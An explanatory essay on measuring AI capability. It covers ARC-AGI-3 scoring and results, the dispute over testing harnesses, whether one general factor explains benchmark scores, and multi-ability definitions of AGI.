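The human baseline is the median number of moves among the testers who finished that level. Because of the squaring, a model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, not 50%. The formula in the paper also squares the cap, which would allow 132%, but the limit stated in the text is 115%.

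Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best tester's performance, and players could score no more than 100% on any level. ARC Prize found that luck could distort this standard, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest route. Under the old cap, a player who was slow on one level also scored below 100% overall, even after easily beating the baseline on all the others.

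Suppose five testers finish a level in 16, 20, 25, 40 and 60 moves. The old baseline would be 20 and the new one would be 25.

| Moves a model takes | Score under the old rules | Score under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 115% |
| 20 | 100% | 115% |
| 25 | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 16% | 25% |

The change makes a large difference in this example, but ARC Prize found that it raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and machines, so the rules were only slightly more generous when the big improvements came. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves. In the example, that limit is 125 moves, where a success would earn only 4%.

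The level scores are then combined into a score for the game, with later levels counting for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. A player who finishes only the first three levels can score at most 6/21, or 29%. The score for a game can't exceed 100%.

All this makes 100% a demanding standard. It represents a hypothetical person who finishes every level of every game at the pace of a typical successful player. Like the experts' score on Humanity's Last Exam, the standard comes from a panel, because nobody played more than a small share of the games. OpenAI used the official gameplay records to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

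### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize released the games, the best of the four models it tested scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. By the end of July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in its provider's. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The December scores below come from Faisal.

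| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
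| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even a model that could finish a game would still need much more exploration than a person. But in the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that works out a game's rules usually plays it about as efficiently as a person.

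The comparison is with the median successful player, so it doesn't show that Astra is better than the best people. Action efficiency also counts only moves. A model can think for any length of time between moves, or simulate a hundred possible moves before making one, without lowering its score. People can think between moves too, but they had a time limit and can't keep nearly as much in mind. Action efficiency is a good measure of how much experience with the game a player needed, which is the focus of Chollet's definition, but it doesn't measure how much work went into using that experience.

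Astra's notes suggest that it did work out the rules. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were and what to do next. In a game with sliding parts, for example, one plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the parts' colours. In a separate trial that let Astra write and run code, it wrote a program to find its way through the maze in tu93. It later added the rules for combat and the movements of the patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that trial as a test of the model and its tools together.

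Astra might also have practised on similar games. Developers can generate and check imitation games automatically, just as they can with grid puzzles. The private games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, calls the model impressive but complains that outsiders know little about how it works. For him, the key question is how robustly it can model an unfamiliar world.

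Much smaller systems can also do well with enough engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that uses an openly available model without internet access. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56 out of 100 on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard after nine hours on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one. A system built for this competition is weaker evidence of general ability than a commercial model with the same score, because its score partly reflects the intelligence of the people who built it.

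### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI raised the issue in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. Its engineers looked at the model's games and saw that it spent a long time on each move but made little progress. They blamed two features of the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 40 pictures. One level in the public games takes about 50 moves, so a model could lose its record of the start before it reached the end.

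OpenAI's own version kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Losing its reasoning and old material during each game therefore explains much of the model's puzzling result.

The 38.3% isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although The Decoder's headline compares them. OpenAI's figure is for the public games, which are easier and aren't used for ARC Prize's official scores. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out a similar mistake in September, when many reports compared Astra's 99.9%, obtained with the provider's harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, obtained with the standard one. Under the same conditions, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

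Constantin's title goes too far in the other direction. Astra did score 96.7% in the provider's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness. But GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. A high score requires both good memory and a better model.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every model the same simple interface and all the information it needs to solve each game. The model only has to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do that. This skill is useful outside these games too, since any sufficiently long job will produce more information than a model can keep in view. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that models can do it fairly well.

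However, the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier without writing it down. If the aim is to compare how well people and machines learn, a harness that erases the model's reasoning after every move puts it at a disadvantage that has little to do with learning. Developers also train these models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and customers use them that way.

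Testing different companies' models through the same interface isn't necessarily fair either. The Decoder reports a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older connection that lacked features already available for Claude. Chollet responded that general-purpose settings are acceptable if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, but he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test. Since September, ARC Prize has published results for both harnesses.

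There are good reasons to exclude custom-built harnesses. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built one using a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several systems that had reached 99% or more on the public games by July, when the best official score was 30.2%. The community scores are self-reported, and anyone can study the public games in advance.

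A provider's memory features contain no hints about the games, so they don't raise the same objection. The 99.9% is therefore the fairer measure of whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. The standard harness is more useful for testing how well a model performs when it has to manage its own memory. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest in a provider's harness, so which company is ahead depends on the harness.

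### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

Some people at OpenAI were ready to call Astra AGI. In his essay, Marcus challenges the company's president, Greg Brockman, for doing so. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, mainly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world. Marcus likewise expects Astra to do best at verifiable tasks and to have a lot of trouble with open-ended ones.

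To anyone who had followed the tests since 2019, this could look like moving the goalposts. Machines passed the first three tests, and each time ARC Prize announced a harder one. The foundation had also encouraged people to see the games as a test for AGI. It put "AGI" in the name and said that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models were to human-level general intelligence. When it published the human results, it presented the dataset as proof that we "do not yet have AGI."

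But ARC Prize had explained its position before any model did well. In its April 2026 paper, when the best published score was 0.5%, it wrote that the tests measure the *remaining* gap between AI and people, and that this gap will keep changing and require new versions of the tests. Its definition of AGI, which was the same in April as in September, covers any skill a human can learn, and these games test only a small part of that range.

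Failure can be evidence against AGI even if success doesn't prove it, just as failing an eye test can show that somebody is unfit to drive, though passing doesn't show that they can. If AGI means learning anything a person can learn, a system that can't learn simple games doesn't qualify, and one that can learn them might still fail at something else. In the spring, the games were among the clearest examples of something that ordinary people could learn and the best models could not, but ARC Prize can no longer use them as evidence that AGI hasn't been achieved.

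The series could still go on forever, with a new version each time a machine passes the old one. It would make sense to stop when nobody can find a kind of task that ordinary people learn easily and machines don't. ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in early 2027, may depart from that principle. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas. Most people seldom have ideas that are new to the world, and AI has just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If ARC Prize can show that members of the public pass the new test, as it did with the old ones, it will have found another real gap. If they can't pass it, ARC Prize will find it much harder to answer the charge that it is moving the goalposts.

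## Whether one general ability explains scores on many benchmarks

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's test scores more than a century ago, and it led to the scientific idea of general intelligence. If a single ability explains a model's scores on many tests, success on a very hard benchmark is also evidence about how well the model would do on many other problems.

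### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, even very different ones. He proposed that a single quantity, *g*, now called the general factor, accounts for this pattern. In people, *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores across a set of tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The versions of *g* that psychologists get from different sets of tests are almost identical, with correlations above 0.95. The general factor also predicts school results and performance at work.

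None of this shows what *g* is. Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, a number that summarises the correlations between test scores, from *psychological g*, a single mental capacity that causes those correlations. The evidence for psychometric *g* is very strong, but psychologists still argue about psychological *g*.

A rival explanation dates from 1916, when Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose the mind has 100 independent skills and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, half of what each one measures, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. A psychologist who analysed the results would find a strong general factor, even though the example includes no general ability.

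### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to give AI models something like an IQ. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind.

The index compares models that have never taken the same tests. Developers stop using a benchmark once it is saturated, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no benchmarks in common. They can still be compared through other models. If model B beat model A on an old test, and model C beat model B on a newer one, C is probably better than A. The index makes all such comparisons at once, using a technique that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers.

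Each model gets a number for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. The formula for the score we should expect is:

> Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Suppose the slope is 1 and the model's capability is one unit above the difficulty. Then e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.37, or 73%. A second unit raises it to 88% and a third to 95%. Each further unit adds less, so the formula allows for saturation.

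Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the original ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the published scores, without using any information about a model's age, maker or computing power. In 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian version, which Barry (2026) recommends in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* because it gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

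The scale is arbitrary in that Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two choices determine all the other scores. Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the formula, a model at 174 should score about 90% on WeirdML.

One number per model predicts benchmark scores well. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in the actual scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model,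 and say they chose it because it was the simplest assumption to try first.

The meaning of a ten-point gap is less clear. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this is true only because Epoch chose that particular S-shaped curve. Another curve could fit the scores equally well and space the models differently, just as the gaps between IQ scores depend on choosing to fit them to a bell curve. Test makers also design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so a steady rise in the index partly reflects their choices. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how fast they are improving.

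### What principal component analysis finds

The index is based on the assumption that models differ in one general ability, so it can't be the main evidence that they do. Principal component analysis doesn't require that assumption. On a chart of mathematics scores against coding scores, each model is a dot. If the two scores are correlated, the dots form a long, thin cloud that runs diagonally. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and the second is the longest direction at right angles to it. With 40 benchmarks the cloud has 40 dimensions, but the calculation is the same. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variation, the cloud is close to a straight line, and a model's position along that line is enough to predict most of its scores.

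That percentage depends heavily on the number of tests. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, the share of the first component is:

> Share = (1 + (number of tests − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of tests

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.3, the first principal component accounts for 48% of the variation among four tests, but only 32% among 40. Even if four tests were uncorrelated, it would account for 25%. So when an analysis of four or five benchmarks finds a larger general factor than psychologists find in people, the small number of tests may be part of the reason.

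AI models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two in different fields. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test would.

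In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variation in scores. It gave every benchmark a positive weight, and no benchmark dominated, as one would expect of a general factor. The second component was much smaller, only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but bad at vision and at FrontierMath's Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

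Other analyses find an even larger first component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a closely related method on 156 models and ten popular benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since tests that correlate so strongly may all be measuring the same thing. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined 54 benchmarks on which models work as agents. Among eight models run in the same harness, the software around the model, the first component accounted for 73.7% of the variation. When the harness also varied, a second component reflected the differences between harnesses, so some apparent differences between models' abilities may come from the harness.

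A strong general factor also lets researchers predict scores without running the tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that the models shared. From a model's scores on five tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and the first ARC-AGI puzzles, they could predict its other published scores with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. They warn that a test with a predictable score can still be worth running, because the individual answers show where a model fails.

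### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Burnham suggests two reasons one component might dominate. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve only that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. But customers want a model that can do everything, so developers work on all of these abilities.

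AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word, yet they outperformed programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether they depend on one general ability (the deep world) or on many separate abilities that improve together (the contingent world). Suppose one company has ten times the budget of another. In the deep world, the richer company spends more on improving the general ability. In the contingent world, it hires more people to work on mathematics, more to work on coding, and so on. In both cases, its model scores higher on nearly every benchmark, and a principal component analysis finds a large general factor.

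The two explanations make different predictions about a developer that concentrates on one skill. Anthropic focused on coding agents, and when Burnham wrote, its models were excellent at coding but unexceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers this slight evidence for the contingent world. The gap has since become less clear. Epoch also calculates versions of its index for mathematics and software, each based only on scores in that field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than at other things. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude models were still stronger in software and weaker in mathematics than they were overall, but that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their overall level in mathematics. Later Claude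 models did very well on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Claude's skill at coding may have carried over to mathematics, as it would if both depended on one general ability, or Anthropic may have decided to work on mathematics as well. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the company trained its models to do.

Burnham thinks developers' spending is stronger evidence for the contingent world. Companies are investing heavily in practice environments for particular industries, which would make little sense if improving one ability improved them all. But he admits that practice in one industry might also help in others.

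He proposes distinguishing the two possibilities by finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and isn't in anyone's training data, then checking whether its scores follow the general factor. It is hard to know what counts as unusual for a system trained on most of the internet. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so a researcher looking for exceptions will overestimate how common they are.

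ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the test Burnham had in mind, because its private games are new and resemble little that people do at work. In the spring of 2026, the frontier models did very well on many other tests but failed almost completely at the games, which fits the contingent world better. By December, the newest models were far better at the games. We would expect this improvement in the deep world, where any model with enough general ability can learn an unfamiliar game, but also if developers had trained their models on imitation games. A direct experiment would be more informative. A company could give one copy of a model extra coding practice, then compare it with the original on tests unrelated to code.

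If one general ability explains scores on many benchmarks, a model that proves famous theorems should also be unusually good at tasks its developers never considered. The model may instead be good at mathematics because someone paid for that ability specifically, in which case the next ability will cost more money.

### Why newer models are better at everything

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age. Most analyses of AI benchmarks mix models from several years, so tests can correlate simply because newer models do better on all of them. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Three companies each release one model a year:

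| Year | Mathematics scores | Law scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10, 15, 20 | 20, 15, 10 |
| 2024 | 40, 45, 50 | 50, 45, 40 |
| 2025 | 70, 75, 80 | 80, 75, 70 |

Within each year, the model that is best at mathematics is the worst at law, and the correlation between the two scores is −1. Across all nine models, the correlation is +0.95, and the first component accounts for 97% of the variation. Anyone who saw only the combined result would conclude that mathematics and law depend on the same ability.

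Epoch AI warns that differences in release date can inflate the general factor in its own data. Results for METR's time horizon, for example, run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and nearly any test would put those two models in the same order. Krakauer measured the effect with 19 models and five benchmarks, and found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each test. After Krakauer subtracted the steady upward trend, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, so a large general factor remains even without the effect of release date.

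Training data may explain part of the remaining correlation between scores. A company that gathers more internet text for training, or filters it better, gets more material on law, chemistry and computer code at the same time. Its model's scores in all three will rise together even if the model learns each subject separately.

Differences in model size may also create the appearance of one general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that methods from psychology go wrong because people have nothing equivalent to the number of parameters in a model, the adjustable values set during training. The standard method, applied to a large collection of results for openly available models, produced a dominant factor that seemed mostly to reflect size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities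 and those capabilities, plus some error, produce the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted scores on benchmarks it had not used better than an alternative based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training.

This is a question of construct validity, because a number labelled "general ability" should measure an ability, not how much a developer spent. But the finding doesn't rule out a general ability, since the factor would also follow size closely if larger models did better at everything because size gave them such an ability. To learn whether size improves one ability or many separate ones, researchers would have to look inside the models or run training experiments.

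### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

The main claim in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is that the factor peaked in early 2024. Krakauer divided models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the same four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (coding).

| Period | Number of models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
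| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, companies at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, so every ability improved together. Later they began to specialise, and trained some models to reason at length before answering.

The last figure, 64%, is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to test whether the result is due to chance. A comparison of the second and third periods on five tests is better because it has seven models in each period. In that comparison, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer interprets this as a real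 divergence between models, but the statistical checks show only that each period has a general factor, not that the difference between the periods is larger than the choice of seven models could produce.

Saturation could also explain the decline. By late 2024 the frontier models scored nearly the same on MMLU. When scores are this close, much of the remaining difference is noise, and noise on one test doesn't correlate with noise on another. The general factor may have been as strong as ever but no longer detectable with the old tests.

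Krakauer also finds that, after removing the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests are negative. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which a model gains one skill at the expense of another, but subtracting a model's overall level from its scores makes most of those correlations negative anyway, since a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. More interestingly, MATH still correlates positively with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K with HumanEval. This suggests that solving difficult problems and carrying out routine steps are partly separate skills.

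### Four abilities instead of one

All these analyses compare models with other models. Adding people to the comparison causes a problem for any single scale of ability. Most people do very well on grid puzzles but would do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. To fit both groups, a single scale would have to rank the puzzles as both easier and harder than the science questions.

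In August 2026, researchers extended Epoch's method from one ability to four. They treated nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional models. Each test draws on the four abilities in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the abilities afterwards, based on which tests depended most on each, rather than defining them in advance.

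| Ability | Tests that define it | Where the best models stood in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | The first two sets of ARC-AGI puzzles; VPCT, a test of visual physics | Probably above average adults and near skilled generalists, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA; FrontierMath; WMDP, a test about hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group of people |
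| Agentic capabilities | Long jobs, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and common sense, such as BoolQ | Unknown, since nobody had run the tests that best define it on recent models |

"Skilled generalists" are highly educated people working outside their own field. The four-ability version predicted scores that the researchers had held back much better than a one-ability version. This is good evidence that one ability isn't enough to explain the scores once people are included.

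The details are much less certain. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, or about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of abilities. The runs gave consistent results only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below average adults in fluid intelligence but would soon pass every human group at agentic work.

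The most striking result, that experts still led in fluid intelligence, comes largely from the first assumption. No group of experts had taken any of the three tests that define that ability. Average adults had taken all three and science graduates one, and experts were assumed to be at least as good. The models' lead in science also needs qualification. The committee of experts on FrontierMath was the group that competed at MIT. Few of them specialized in the subjects tested, and they had little time for each problem. On WMDP's chemistry questions, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model 81%. The researchers think this reflects how widely a model can recall facts more than how well it does science.

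The analysis also came out just before GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3. The August model projected that machines would reach experts' fluid intelligence in spring 2027. It included no ARC-AGI-3 results, and that benchmark's games may not depend on the same ability as the grid puzzles, but the lead it estimated for people has probably shrunk or disappeared.

### From a general factor to general intelligence

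As Krakauer says, AI models have general intelligence in Spearman's sense, a factor common to scores on many tests. But AGI usually means a machine that can do the whole range of things people can do, and a general factor is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

A general factor in benchmark scores is neither sufficient nor necessary for general ability. Chess programs that are better at openings are also better at endgames and tactics, so a set of chess tests would reveal a very large general factor among them, even though none of them can write a letter. The factor describes how the programs differ on the tests they took and gives no information about other tests. Conversely, if every frontier model could do everything a person can do and scored 100% on every benchmark, their scores would not differ, so there would be no general factor even though the models were fully general.

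In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor across 591 language models and preferred to call it general *achievement*. According to Krakauer's summary of their work, the scores resembled crystallised intelligence, meaning the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired, and gave little sign of fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems. The evidence for fluid ability is better now, mostly because of ARC-AGI-3.

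The factor does justify calling a model "general" in a more modest sense, because a model that leads on several expert exams will very probably do well on the next one, even in another subject, which a program with a single narrow skill could not do. Examiners can infer much more from a person's scores, because psychologists have compared *g* with people's schooling, jobs and health as well as their results on other exams. The same kind of inference has already failed once for machines, when models that excelled at graduate-level science could not finish a simple game. To test whether a machine has the same range of abilities as a person, researchers would have to start from a list of the abilities people have, including those too ordinary for a benchmark designed to distinguish between current models.

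## Comparing AI with people ability by ability

Psychologists have been classifying human mental abilities for more than a century. AI researchers have begun to test models on each of these abilities, including some that expert exams don't cover, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Under this approach, a model that proves a famous theorem gets credit for mathematics but still has to pass the tests of other abilities.

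### A score out of 100 for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of test results using the same family of methods that produced the general factor. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and many narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a target, at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow it to some extent.

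The paper uses ten broad areas and gives each of them 10% of the total.

| Area | The kind of thing a tester asks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Does a sandwich take longer to make than bread? | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry, probability or calculus | 4% | 10% |
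| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Describe the plot of a film seen last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape can't fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
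| Auditory processing | Say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 lost 43 points, 39 of them for memory, sight, hearing and speed. Researchers call a profile like this "jagged". Most people would find many of the failed tasks easier than calculus, on which GPT-5 got full marks.

With those full marks, the score also can't reflect what happened in mathematics a year later. A model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10% as one that is good at school and college problems. This limit is deliberate, since a well-educated adult can't prove famous conjectures either, and it makes the score almost the opposite of FrontierMath.

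The 100% mark is still higher than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents somebody who has mastered every area tested, so plenty of graduates would fall short. The paper describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to train on the answers. Anyone can grade a model by hand, but two graders may arrive at different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises the Hendrycks definition for specifying exactly which people AI is compared with, but finds that it doesn't settle whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when somebody prompts it.

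In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Their project web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Models have improved so much since GPT-5 that its 57% is a poor guide to what the newest ones would score.

### How a total can hide a zero

Suppose two systems both score 90%.

| | Long-term memory storage | Each of the nine other areas | Total |
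|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| System B | 9% | 9% | 90% |

System B is slightly imperfect at everything. System A could do a company's accounts very well one day and remember nothing about the company the next. Hendrycks and colleagues use a system like A as an example of how the total score can mislead, and they recommend publishing the full profile of abilities alongside it.

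Another remedy is to combine the scores differently. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so strength in one area can't make up for a zero in another. System B would still score 90%, but System A would score zero.

The paper applies the geometric mean to real results. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture, which gives an ordinary average of 80 but a geometric mean of 6.3. The geometric mean is above zero only because the calculation replaces the zero with a tiny number. Using 0.0001 reproduces the 6.3, while using 1 would have given about 40. It's hard to put much trust in a score that depends so heavily on which number replaces a zero.

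The overall score also depends on how the areas are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 97% if only its three strongest areas counted and 23% if only its three weakest did.

### DeepMind's comparison with a cross-section of people

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI called Levels of AGI. As Krakauer summarises it, the scale separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many tasks it can do). A champion Go program would rank very high on depth and very low on breadth. The scale defines its levels by percentiles of human performance, but it does not specify which abilities to test.

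Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, supplied DeepMind's list in March 2026. Eight of its ten faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

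The remaining two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Mathematics is not listed as a separate faculty. DeepMind wants testers to measure speed across all the faculties.

Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private, independently checked questions in varied formats. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people. The sample should represent the adult population in traits such as age and sex, except that everyone in it has finished secondary school or the equivalent. Finally, they work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

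DeepMind doesn't add the ten results together, so it doesn't need to weight them, though testers still have to decide how to combine the tasks within each faculty. It says that a system below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses, and that a system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations.

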